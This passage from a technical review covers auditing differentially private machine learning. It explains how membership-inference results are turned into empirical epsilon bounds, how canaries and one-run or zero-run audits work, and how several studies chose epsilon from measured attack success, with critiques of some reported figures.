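The auditor starts by choosing a threat model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes two common ones. In a white-box audit, the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients at every training step and can insert any gradients they choose. In a black-box audit, the attacker can only add records to the training data and examine the finished model. Some black-box attackers can read the model's final weights, while others can only query it.

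A white-box audit is the better test of the proof and the code, because the proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every step. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) audited an image classifier this way and found an epsilon of at least 1.8, compared with a theoretical epsilon of 4. A hospital that only lets outsiders submit scans and read the diagnoses would learn more about its actual exposure from a query-only audit. If it later publishes the weights, it needs a new audit with a stronger attacker.

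An attack that breaks the theoretical limit proves that something is wrong, but it doesn't locate the bug. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the program's internal steps. It runs an algorithm on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the algorithm on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded outputs at those steps. Code that is supposed to depend only on the noisy outputs should behave identically in both runs, so any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise. The tool found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. A team that mainly fears a clipping bug may find this less work than an attack, though it doesn't measure how much a correct program leaks.

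### From guesses to an empirical epsilon

Next, the auditor chooses the records to test, which can be real training records or canaries made for the purpose. The auditor then flips a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the training data. Without this randomisation, members and non-members might differ for reasons unrelated to training.

After training, the attack gives every test record a score that should be higher for members. The score can be as simple as the model's error with the sign reversed, or come from a stronger attack such as LiRA. The auditor labels the records above a threshold as members and calculates the TPR and FPR. The threshold should be chosen on separate records, because choosing the one that performs best on the test records can inflate the measured success by chance.

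Rearranging the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ gives the conversion:

empirical epsilon = ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack flags 200 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. With a negligible delta, the formula gives an empirical epsilon of ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. These rates are estimates and might differ on another 2,000 records, so to avoid overstating epsilon, the auditor uses a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR. The one-sided 95% limits are about 17.9% and 1.7%, which reduce the empirical epsilon to about 2.4.

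The upper limit on the FPR is essential because a high enough threshold produces no false positives in any finite sample. Dividing by an FPR of zero would make the estimated epsilon infinite. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that this would classify a procedure as non-private purely because of estimation error.

The same limits also cap the lower bound on epsilon that a perfect attack can give. Suppose an attack flags all 1,000 members and none of the 1,000 non-members. If its true TPR were 99.7%, it would still flag all 1,000 members about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. The lower limit for the TPR is therefore 99.7%, and by the same reasoning the upper limit for the FPR is 0.3%. The lower bound on epsilon is then ln(0.997 / 0.003), or about 5.8, even if the model has memorised every record.

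| Members tested (and as many non-members) | Highest empirical epsilon, one-sided 95% limits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 10.4 |

Testing ten times as many records raises the largest epsilon an audit can demonstrate by only 2.3. An auditor needs at least 8,900 members and 8,900 non-members to show that a claimed epsilon of 8 is false, even with an attack that never makes a mistake.

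Each of the two limits also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Using 97.5% limits reduces this to 5% and lowers the cap for 1,000 members from 5.8 to 5.6. Steinke and colleagues explain that the confidence level describes the audit, not anyone's belief about the model. If the true epsilon is 4, at most one audit in 20 at the 95% level will report more than 4.

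### Choosing canaries

The choice of test records can affect measured success more than the choice of attack. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) audited a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without privacy, using only the model's error as the score. At an FPR of 5%, the attack detected 6% of randomly chosen images, close to the 5% expected from guessing. When they gave the images wrong labels, it detected 100%, because a model can only learn that a particular cat is a "truck" by memorising the picture.

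Strange canaries are usually the easiest to detect, but they can damage the model, and results from them may not persuade a patient that ordinary records are safe. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend auditing with several kinds of canary. If the guarantee is meant to cover users, they also recommend repeating each canary as many times as the most prolific user could appear in the data.

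Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are unusual but still resemble real text. They had Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, write internal emails for an American energy company around the year 2000 at different sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common. The emails read normally at 0.8 and look like random fragments at 3. Writing them requires knowing only the general format of the private data, so the canaries use no privacy budget and the team can inspect them freely.

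They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the Enron emails. They made 6,000 canaries of each type, put a random 3,000 into the training data and left out the rest. A canary's score was the increase in its log probability after fine-tuning, which corrects for some texts being more predictable than others to begin with.

Mitchell and colleagues report μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, instead of epsilon. At each threshold they calculate

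μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. A TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%, for example, gives a μ of 1.35. They take the largest value, ignoring thresholds that put fewer than 30 canaries on either side, and resample the scores to get a 95% confidence interval. To keep μ finite, they add 0.5 to each count and divide by 3,001, so a perfect attack scores 7.17. Like the 5.8 above, this ceiling reflects the number of canaries and not the model. Taking the largest of many noisy values also tends to push the estimate up, so it is better suited to comparing canaries than to certifying a bound.

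The older canaries in the comparison were real emails, real openings with machine-written endings, a form filled in with invented personal details, a never-seen pair of words repeated 30 times, and random words. With ten copies of each canary in the training data, the high-temperature emails gave the strongest membership attacks, and on the 12-billion-parameter model the attack separated members from non-members perfectly. When the attacker had to complete a canary from its opening, emails written at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best.

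Random words did worse unless the data contained many copies of them. The fine-tuning method changes only a small set of added weights, which can store little text that the model cannot predict at all. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the best temperature rose from about 1 with the smallest set of added weights to 2 with the largest.

The choice of canary matters most for models that appear safe. Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller model with DP-SGD, including one copy of each canary in the data and adding so little noise that the formal guarantee, a μ of about 13,000, was meaningless. Only the synthetic emails produced an estimate above 1.35, so an auditor using any of the older canaries would have found no serious leakage. These results come from one collection of emails, and a team with other data would need to write its own prompt.

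Results with ten copies of a record can't be compared with an epsilon for single records, because using ten copies tests how well the training hides a group of ten records.

They also considered an attacker who never sees the model, only 100,000 emails it generated. The attacker fine-tunes a second model on those emails and uses it to score the canaries. This was much weaker than attacking the model directly but still detected many members, so a team that releases only synthetic data should still audit it.

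### Many training runs or one

The confidence limits above assume independent trials. In the classic audit, each trial is a whole training run, so 1,000 member trials and 1,000 non-member trials require training 2,000 models, half of them with the same canary in the training data. Few teams can train a large network that many times.

Steinke and colleagues flip a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, then train one model. They sort the canaries by score, guess "member" for those at the top and "non-member" for those at the bottom, and abstain on the rest. If training is differentially private with parameter ε and negligible delta, the probability of getting at least a given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

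Suppose the auditor plants about half of 1,000 canaries, guesses whether each of 200 was planted, and gets 170 right. This 85% success rate corresponds to an epsilon of 1.7. The lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 80%, so the audit's lower bound on epsilon is about 1.4.

Because the coin flips are independent, the proof avoids the 1,000-fold increase in privacy loss that could result from changing 1,000 records at once. A positive delta adds at most 2δ times the number of canaries to the probability of error. With 1,000 canaries and a delta of 0.00001, that is at most 2 percentage points and usually far less.

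One-run audits give valid lower bounds, but these can stay far below the true epsilon however many canaries there are. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate this with procedures that have no finite epsilon:

- A procedure that publishes one random record gives an auditor no information about the many other records they have to guess about.
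- A procedure that publishes the whole dataset once in 1,000 runs will almost certainly look harmless in the single run the auditor sees.
- A procedure that takes a list of secret bits and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd gives away the last bit to anyone who knows the rest. An auditor who has randomised all the bits learns nothing about any of them.

Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run. If two canaries are similar, planting one also changes the other's score. Adding canaries raises the cap set by the sample size, but according to *UniAud* (2025) it also makes one-run audits lose more power.

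Dagréou and colleagues designed canaries to reduce interference. Their method, IBIS, first estimates how removing each training image would change every image's score, and selects images that strongly affect their own score but not each other's. It then adjusts the pixels to make the canaries easier to detect, while penalizing pairs that the model represents similarly. On a CIFAR-10 model without formal privacy, the penalty raised the TPR at an FPR of 5% from 11% to 31%.

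Making 1,000 of these canaries and running the one-run audit took about 1.3 hours on one graphics processor. A many-run audit with 1,288 training runs took 170 hours but reached a TPR of 72%, compared with an average of 31% across 15 one-run audits, the lowest of which reached 17%. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because the many-run audit tested one carefully designed canary repeatedly, while each one-run audit averaged over 1,000 different canaries.

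The differences between canaries shrink when the model has a formal privacy guarantee. The table shows the average empirical epsilon from 15 one-run audits of CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

| Theoretical epsilon | IBIS canaries | Mislabelled images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
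| 10 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Many of the standard deviations are as large as the averages. For epsilon between 1 and 4, the choice of canary makes no clear difference, and an auditor could hardly distinguish a model trained at epsilon 1 from one trained at epsilon 4.

### Auditing a model that already exists

A regulator or patient group usually can't plant records in the training data, because the model is already trained. If the developer set aside a random part of the data before training, that split can replace the coin flips, and the one-run analysis applies. Otherwise, the auditor has to collect some records known to be in the training data and others known not to be.

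*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. An attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary without using the model, so a careless audit would find leakage even in a model that had learned nothing.

To correct for this, the audit uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a record is a member from the record alone. If that probability is 50%, a correct guess counts in full. If it is 80%, the odds of membership were already 4 to 1 without the model, and in the Gaussian version of the audit a correct guess counts only one time in four. At 99%, it counts one time in 99. The more the two groups differ, the fewer guesses count and the weaker the audit becomes.

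They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with machine-generated text as the non-members. With the most conservative of six classifiers, the lower bound on μ rose from 0.17 after 37 passes over the data to 0.67 after 150. A μ of 0.67 corresponds to an attack success rate of about 63%. Without the correction, the bounds would have been 0.73 and 1.86. Some of this difference arises because the method is conservative, so the difference doesn't measure the bias exactly.

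In another test, the members were Enron emails and the non-members came from a collection used for spam research. The classifiers could tell the collections apart almost perfectly, and the corrected lower bound was zero. That result does not show whether the model leaks, because hardly any comparable records remained. Even an official test set can be unsuitable as a source of non-members. In a collection of wildlife photographs, classifiers could often distinguish training images from supposedly equivalent test images.

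The correction depends on how well the classifier detects differences between members and non-members. If it misses one, the audit may wrongly attribute that difference to the model, and no test can rule this out. Cebere and colleagues recommend trying several classifiers and publishing them so that others can look for differences the classifiers missed.

| | Many-run audit | One-run audit | Zero-run audit |
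|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Hundreds or thousands | One | None |
| Access needed | Control over the training data in every run | Control over the training data once | The finished model, known members and known non-members |
| Main assumption | Runs are independent | Coin flips for the canaries are independent | The classifier captures how members and non-members differ |
| Main weakness | Cost | Interference between canaries | No result if the groups are too different |

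### The model or the procedure that made it

Epsilon describes a training procedure, but the risk to patients comes from the one model a hospital releases. Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) propose a separate measure for a single trained model, called Epsilon*. It compares the model's errors on its training records with its errors on other records from the same population. The model stays fixed, so the only randomness comes from which record the attacker tests.

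Epsilon* is the logarithm of the largest value that either of these ratios reaches at any threshold:

(TPR − δ) / FPR  or  (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)

The measure can't go below zero, and its full definition includes the reversed ratios in case the attack does worse than chance. A team needs only the model's predictions and the two sets of records to calculate it, so they can compare versions of a model without retraining. It also works for training methods with no randomness, which can't have a meaningful finite epsilon.

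The ratios are often largest when the TPR or FPR is close to 0 or 1, where a few records can greatly change the result. Negoescu and colleagues therefore fit bell curves to transformed versions of the errors and calculate the rates from the curves. This makes Epsilon* more stable and avoids the sample-size cap, but it relies on the curves being accurate where there are few or no records. For example, a hospital with 1,000 non-members can't observe an FPR of one in 100,000, so the TPR at that FPR comes only from the fitted curves.

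They calculated Epsilon* for more than 500 models trained on two public datasets. Epsilon* was lower when they trained with differential privacy, and it stayed below the epsilon used in training. They also proved that the corresponding lower bound for the whole training procedure is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(Epsilon*) over training runs. Suppose nine runs out of ten produce a model with an Epsilon* of 0.7 and the tenth produces one with 3.9. The bound for the procedure can then be as high as 1.9, but a hospital that tests one of the nine ordinary models will see only 0.7.

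An Epsilon* above the theoretical epsilon is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee is false. To prove that, the auditor needs randomised membership and confidence limits based on actual counts.

### Which rate to report

The same attack can yield very different values of epsilon depending on which of its rates the auditor converts. LiRA's average success rate on the unprotected CIFAR-10 models misses most of the leakage. That rate, 63.8%, implies an epsilon of only about 0.6, whereas LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% implies 4.4, and its TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001% implies 7.7, before allowing for sampling error.

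Measuring a low FPR requires many non-members. Even if an attack produces no false positives, the auditor has to test about 300,000 non-members to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.001%. For an FPR below 1%, about 300 are enough. An auditor with a few thousand records should therefore report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, or perhaps 0.1%, and avoid claims about lower FPRs.

Averaging over records can also hide leakage. Suppose a hospital trains on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have such unusual records that an attack always recognises them but can only guess about the rest. The overall success rate is 50.5%. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR is about 2%, which implies an epsilon of at least 0.7. If the auditor tests only patients with similarly unusual records, the TPR at the same FPR is 100%, which implies an epsilon of at least 4.6.

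A useful audit therefore reports results for the most exposed group as well as for everyone. The auditor has to define that group in advance, for example as patients with rare diagnoses, or identify it with separate models. If the auditor instead picked the patients whose membership the attack happened to guess correctly, any model would look dangerous.

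## How can measured attack success guide the choice of epsilon?

An audit measures leakage at one epsilon. To choose between several, a team can train models at, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, run the same attack on each, and plot attack success against epsilon. It then picks the largest epsilon at which attack success stays below the level it can tolerate. Unlike calibration from theory alone, this method accounts for the records, the model and the learning rate, but its result holds only for the attack the team ran.

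### Reading the curve

Erlingsson and colleagues varied the noise in their classifier of shopping records and measured the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%. Random guessing would give a true positive rate of 5%.

| Epsilon | Model accuracy | Attack TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 8.9% |

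A team that would accept a TPR of 8% could use an epsilon of 10, or perhaps 15. If it would accept 9%, it could use 100 and get a much more accurate model. But an audit with 1,000 members could hardly distinguish an epsilon of 10 from one of 100, because TPR rises by only about one percentage point between 10 and 80, and the standard error is about 0.8 points.

Epsilon is easier to choose when attack success rises steeply with it. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) cites results for CIFAR-10 in which an attack was right 50.8% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 58.3% at 8. If a team would accept 55%, a straight line between those points gives an epsilon of about 5. Two points don't show the curve's shape, so the team would have to train and attack a model at 5 before relying on that estimate. The model's accuracy on its training data fell from 94.4% without differential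 privacy to 68.6% at an epsilon of 8 and 24.7% at 1.

Attack success measured on one dataset is a poor guide to choosing epsilon for another. In *Stolen Memories* (2019), German Credit was the only dataset where an epsilon of 16 gave good protection with almost no loss of accuracy. On the others, either the attack worked about as well as on the unprotected model or the private model was much less accurate.

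The range of epsilons tested also matters. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), a study of biomedical models, tests six values from 0.4 to 10 and excludes higher ones because of the three tiers in *How to DP-fy ML*. A team that does the same won't learn whether a larger value would be tolerable for its data.

### Privacy gained for accuracy lost

*Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2019) plots curves of this kind for five datasets, including one of hospital stays in Texas. It measures attack success by the area under the ROC curve, an average measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

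Bernau and colleagues also propose a ratio, φ (phi), for finding where on the curve noise weakens the attack most relative to the accuracy lost. It divides the share of the attack's advantage that the noise removes by the share of the model's accuracy that it removes, both measured from the level of guessing. Suppose a model with 10 classes is 80% accurate and an attack on it has an area of 0.70. Guessing would give 10% and 0.50. With noise, the accuracy falls to 52% and the area to 0.60. The attack has lost 50% of its advantage over guessing (0.10 of 0.20) and the model has lost 40% (28 of 70 points), so φ is 1.25. When φ is above 1, the noise reduces the attack's advantage proportionally more than the model's. They cap φ at 2 because it grows without limit when accuracy barely changes.

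On four of the five datasets, φ exceeded 1 only within a limited range of epsilons, and no such range was found on the fifth. But a good ratio doesn't guarantee an accurate model. For the version of the Texas data with 100 medical procedures to predict, at an epsilon of 0.9 the stronger attack did no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy on its own training data had dropped from 86% to 22%. With 300 procedures, reducing the attack to guessing took an epsilon of 0.3, and the training accuracy was 2%. A hospital that insists on reducing the attack to chance may therefore end up with a model that has learned almost nothing.

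The study also compared DP-SGD with adding noise to each patient's record before training. The second method reduced the attack's success to chance on the Texas data at an epsilon of 6,382. The total is so large because it adds up an epsilon of 1 for each of 6,382 features. Bernau and colleagues conclude that epsilon alone is unsuitable for comparing methods, and advise teams to report an attack's measured success alongside epsilon.

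### Gu and Chen's most exposed record

Gu and Chen (2024), in *Calibrating Practical Privacy Risks for Differentially Private Machine Learning*, base the choice on the most exposed record instead of an average. They train 1,000 shadow models at the epsilon under test, with a coin flip deciding whether each image goes into each model's training data. An offline version of LiRA then guesses, for every model, whether each image was in the training data. An image's attack success rate is the share of its 1,000 guesses that are correct. Gu and Chen call the highest rate of any image the sensitivity of the dataset.

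If the highest attack success rate is close to 0.5, the researchers consider the dataset insensitive and would allow a larger epsilon. If it is close to 1, the dataset needs a smaller epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, the rate varied considerably across MNIST, two datasets similar to it, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet. It was about 0.5 for randomly generated data.

Gu and Chen call two epsilons "approximately equivalent" if the highest attack success rate is about the same with one epsilon on the original dataset as with the other on a modified version. They aim to modify a dataset so that it can tolerate a larger epsilon. To do this, they propose feature masking, which blanks out the pixels that reveal the most about who is in a picture.

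Masking starts with two models trained on the same pictures. The utility model performs the intended task, such as recognising facial expressions, and the identity model recognises the person. A tool called SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to each model's answers, which gives every pixel a utility score and an identity score. An optimiser then chooses which pixels to keep, maximising their total utility score while keeping their total identity score below a fraction 1 − α of the original total. With α at 0.2, the remaining pixels can carry at most 80% of the identity score. In the 3% of cases with no solution, Gu and Chen remove the pixels with the highest identity scores.

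The experiments tested this on three collections of facial expressions (JAFFE, RaFD and TFEID) and on 100-Driver, a set of distracted-driver pictures. The table compares the original and masked versions when the highest attack success rate is about 0.54. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the original pictures without privacy protection.

| Dataset | Images | Epsilon, original | Accuracy | Epsilon, masked | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
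|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 210 | 1.73 | 18.2% | 6.87 | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| RaFD | 80 | 1.65 | 17.2% | 6.54 | 29.1% | 29.3% |
| TFEID | 80 | 1.78 | 17.6% | 4.33 | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| 100-Driver | 35,208 | 2.13 | 57.3% | 7.14 | 63.7% | 72.1% |

On these figures, masking lets a team raise epsilon by a factor of 2.4 to 4.0. Gu and Chen claim in their introduction that the factor is 5 to 10 and that model quality improves by 22% to 41%. Neither claim matches the table, where quality improves by 6 to 15 percentage points, or 11% to 84% in relative terms.

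The gain also depends partly on the tool that scores the pixels. When Gu and Chen replaced SHAP with LIME, optimised masking on 100-Driver did no better than blanking out 30% of the pixels at random.

The method takes a lot of computing time. Training 1,000 small networks (ResNet-18) took 19 hours on one graphics processor, and training 1,000 larger ones (ResNet-101) took 42 hours. At that rate, a curve with eight epsilons would take about 6 days with the small network and 14 with the large one, and the masked dataset needs its own curve. Even the 42 hours look too low for 100-Driver, because they allow only two and a half minutes per model, and the planned 150 passes over half the images, in batches of 5, would take about half a million steps. Unless training stopped almost immediately, a team with a dataset of that size should expect to need much more time.

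### Is 0.54 better than guessing?

Gu and Chen treat 0.5 as the score of an attack that has learned nothing. That is right for a single image, but they measure the highest score among many images, and such an attack will score above 0.5 on some of them by luck. The calculations below are a check on their results and don't appear in their paper.

An attack that guesses at random 1,000 times on each image will be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The highest accuracy on any one image is therefore expected to be about 53.8% among 80 images, 54.4% among JAFFE's 210 images, and 56.5% among 100-Driver's 35,208 images.

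An attack on the three face datasets would score roughly 0.54 if the models leaked nothing. RaFD has the same score at an epsilon of 1.65 and, after masking, at 6.54, but the attack may have failed both times, so the matching scores aren't evidence that the two models leak equally.

For 100-Driver, 0.54 is lower than guessing should produce. The 0.525 that Gu and Chen report for JAFFE at an epsilon of 1 is also too low, since with guessing, the best score among 210 images would be that low only about once in 100,000 experiments. The scores must come from something other than the procedure described, perhaps an average or a subset of the images. The 0.5 for random data raises the same doubt. On the original datasets the scores rose with epsilon, so the measure probably responds to leakage at larger values. But the comparison in the table is at the bottom of the range, where chance affects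 the scores most.

A team can check whether the highest score is due to chance without training more models. It shuffles the labels that say which images were in which model, recalculates the highest score, and repeats this many times. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the attack has found no evidence of leakage. To estimate the leakage, the team can use half of the shadow models to find the most exposed image and the other half to measure the attack's success rate on it. Reducing the effect of chance by adding models is slow, since it would take about 15,000 models per epsilon to bring the highest of 80 random-guessing scores down to 0.51.

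The attack also seems to be weaker than standard LiRA, which compares a record's score with scores for the same record under models that weren't trained on it. Gu and Chen describe fitting one bell curve to the scores of all the images left out of a model and labeling an image a member if it scores above the middle. An easy image scores above the middle whether or not the model trained on it, so the attack always labels it a member, and its success rate on that image is 0.5 however much the model leaks about it. The fixed threshold also produces many false positives, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who needs to identify a few members reliably.

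Even a perfectly measured match would apply only to this attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, JAFFE's original epsilon of 1.73 limits the TPR of every possible attack to about 0.6%, while an epsilon of 6.87 limits it only to 96%.

### What the masks do to accuracy and to the guarantee

The accuracies in the table are also odd. Noise normally lowers accuracy, but on the three face datasets, the private models trained on masked pictures are as accurate as the non-private models trained on complete pictures, or slightly more accurate. The non-private models are also poor, given that random guessing among seven expressions would be right 14% of the time. If a fifth of the pictures are for testing, as Gu and Chen state, RaFD and TFEID have 16 test pictures each, so each picture changes the accuracy by about 6 percentage points. A difference of 11 or 12 points is then about two pictures per test.

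Masking may help by removing distractions, and Gu and Chen found that light masking raised accuracy even without DP-SGD. But they make a separate mask for each class of picture, so the pattern of blank pixels can reveal the class. If the classes are expressions and the test pictures received the same masks, the model could recognise the mask instead of the face. If the classes are people, the mask on each picture identifies the person in it. In either case, nobody would know which mask to apply to a new, unlabelled picture. Using one mask for all pictures, in training and testing, would solve these problems and show how much of the gain remains.

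The masks also mean that the accountant's epsilon does not apply to the original pictures. DP-SGD limits how much one masked picture can affect the trained model. But the identity model learns from all the pictures, so adding one can change the pixel scores and therefore the masks on every other picture in the training set. In RaFD, one original picture could affect all 80 masked ones, so an epsilon of 6.54 per masked picture could add up to more than 500 for the original.

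A team could fix this by choosing the mask without looking at the private pictures. It could calculate the mask from a public collection of faces, or decide in advance to blank out the background and hair. Changing one original picture would then change only one masked picture, so the accountant's epsilon would apply. Alternatively, the team could train the identity and utility models privately, add noise to the pixel scores, and count all of this towards the privacy budget. With 80 pictures, that much noise would probably make the scores useless.

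### Matching the noise to the dataset

In *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021), Bernau, Keller and colleagues instead start from the highest confidence an attacker is allowed to reach, here 90%, which corresponds to an epsilon of 2.2. They then test whether an attacker can get near the limit that this epsilon sets. Their "dataset sensitivity" is the distance between a dataset and its most dissimilar neighbour, not an attack success rate.

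Their attacker knows both candidate datasets, sees the noisy gradient at each of 30 training steps, and after every step updates its estimate of the probability that a particular record was used. This is as much as the definition of differential privacy allows an attacker to know, so the test is much more demanding than LiRA. They repeated the test 1,000 times on 100 images from MNIST and on 1,000 records each from a shopping dataset (Purchase-100) and a census dataset (Adult).

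The standard noise was often larger than these datasets needed. If neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, DP-SGD has to allow for two clipped gradients that point in opposite directions, at a distance of twice the clipping threshold. Real records from one source rarely differ that much. For Purchase-100, an epsilon of 2.2 permits a membership advantage of 0.23, but the attacker achieved only 0.10. By Bernau and colleagues' own formula for Gaussian noise, that corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.95. (The version they print for converting an advantage back into epsilon lacks a factor of 2 and would give half that.)

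They therefore scaled the noise to the largest difference that actually occurred. To find it with little computation, they assumed that dissimilar records have dissimilar gradients and searched for the most dissimilar records, using a measure suited to each kind of data. With less noise, the models were more accurate, and the attacker's advantage on Purchase-100 rose to 0.25, which is within sampling error of the permitted level.

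When neighbouring datasets differed by adding or removing a record, there was no gain on MNIST or Purchase-100, because many gradients had lengths equal to the clipping threshold. A team can check whether the same is true of its own model by measuring its gradient lengths.

As Bernau and colleagues acknowledge, reducing the noise this way narrows the guarantee from all datasets to the dataset at hand and its possible neighbours within the available data. A patient more unusual than anyone in that data would have less protection than the epsilon suggests. The amount of noise also now depends on the private records, so it can reveal something about them.

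The curve also depends on the attack used. In their experiments, this attack did much better than the simple attack of Yeom and colleagues on all three datasets and at every epsilon. A team that plots the simple attack will therefore get a larger epsilon from the same models.

### The privacy cost of choosing epsilon

Any method that uses private records to choose epsilon has a similar leak, because the chosen value is published and the accountant doesn't cover it. Suppose a hospital will use the largest epsilon of 2, 4 and 8 at which no patient's attack success rate exceeds 0.6. One patient has a rare disease and reaches 0.7 at both 4 and 8, while everyone else stays below 0.55. The hospital therefore chooses 2, but it would have chosen 8 if this patient weren't in the data. Someone who knows about the other patients and reads that the model has an epsilon of 2 can conclude that this patient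 was treated there.

The highest success rate is especially bad in this respect because it depends on a single person by design. Publishing the whole curve would reveal more than publishing only the chosen epsilon.

The practical harm is probably small in most cases. A choice between three values conveys at most 1.6 bits of information, and few outsiders know enough to interpret it. But the hospital can no longer say that an epsilon of 2 covers everything it released. There are several ways to repair this:

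- The hospital can plot the curve on public records that resemble its own and use the private ones only for the final training run. Curves differ between datasets, so it should then choose a smaller epsilon than the public curve suggests.
- It can plot the curve with the records of patients who have agreed to this and leave them out of the final training data. The epsilon then doesn't depend on the patients in the final model, whose guarantee is intact. The volunteers have no formal protection against what the choice reveals.
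- It can make the choice itself differentially private and add the cost to the total. The exponential mechanism can choose between options in this way, but it needs a score that no single record can change much. The highest success rate fails that test. An average is better, although one record also influences the models that attack all the others, so its effect on the average is hard to bound.

The same reasoning applies to α in feature masking, which Gu and Chen chose by comparing accuracies on the private pictures.

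### Sleep and stress data from 600 students

In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) had to choose an epsilon for a real release of health data. About 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont had worn rings that track sleep and heart rate and answered weekly surveys about stress. The team wanted to publish synthetic records with similar statistics. They generated these records with AIM, an algorithm that takes noisy measurements of selected relationships between columns.

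Removing names did not stop Ghasemizade and colleagues from linking four rows in the ring data to rows in the survey. They matched the rows by week, stress score and approximate hours of sleep.

They then generated synthetic data at seven values of epsilon and repeated earlier analyses on it. R² measures how well a model predicts stress from the survey answers. The other columns show how the stress score changes with each week of the semester and with each hour of sleep above a student's own average.

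| Epsilon | R² | Change per week | Change per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.710 | −0.331 | −0.897 |
| 1 | 0.386 | −0.048 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.606 | −0.156 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.680 | −0.210 | −0.316 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −0.334 | −0.214 |
| 20 | 0.641 | −0.270 | −0.944 |
| 50 | 0.726 | −0.404 | −0.576 |
| 100 | 0.733 | −0.460 | −0.679 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues prefer an epsilon of 5. At that value, predictions are nearly as good as with the original data, and both effects have the right sign. However, the effect of sleep is only about a third of its true size, which would matter to anyone studying sleep. The results also vary irregularly from one row to the next. For example, the R² is worse at 20 than at 5, so the small differences between 5 and 10 may be due to chance.

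Generating synthetic data repeatedly is slow, so the membership-inference attack was run only at an epsilon of 10 and only on eight rows, the four linked ones from each dataset. The attacker generates many synthetic datasets with and without the target row and measures the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row in each. If the nearest row in the published data is closer than a threshold, the attacker guesses that the target was in the original data. Six of the eight results were close to guessing, one was marginally better and one was worse.

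The inference that an epsilon of 5 is fairly conservative rests on an attack that failed at 10. An epsilon of 5 does give a stronger guarantee than 10, but the same reasoning would justify 10 itself, and perhaps 20 or 50 if the attack failed there too. The attack set no upper limit, and the usefulness of the data decided the choice. A better test would include the students with the most unusual answers, since a row that is easy to link doesn't necessarily affect the synthetic data. It would also test all of a student's weekly rows together, because a real attacker would want to know about the student and not about one week.

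Ghasemizade and colleagues argue that each team should compare several values of epsilon for its own data and purposes, and they don't recommend an epsilon of 5 for other datasets. They acknowledge that they didn't try stronger attacks.

### When reconstruction sets the budget

The appropriate epsilon can change by many orders of magnitude depending on which attack a team chooses to defend against. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, argue that membership inference has very little practical relevance for medical scans, because an attacker must already have a scan to test whether the model was trained on it, and hospitals guard their scans well. They suggest that patients worry more about someone reconstructing a scan from the model.

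They considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker has the target scan and only needs to match it to the model. A slightly weaker attacker lacks the scan but has an algorithm that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and only has to recognise which happened. For these two, theory gives an upper limit on success. The third, which they call realistic, can tamper with the model before training but knows nothing about the scans except facts such as their dimensions. They tested this attacker by running an attack, and counted a reconstruction as successful if it was more than 80% similar to a real image.

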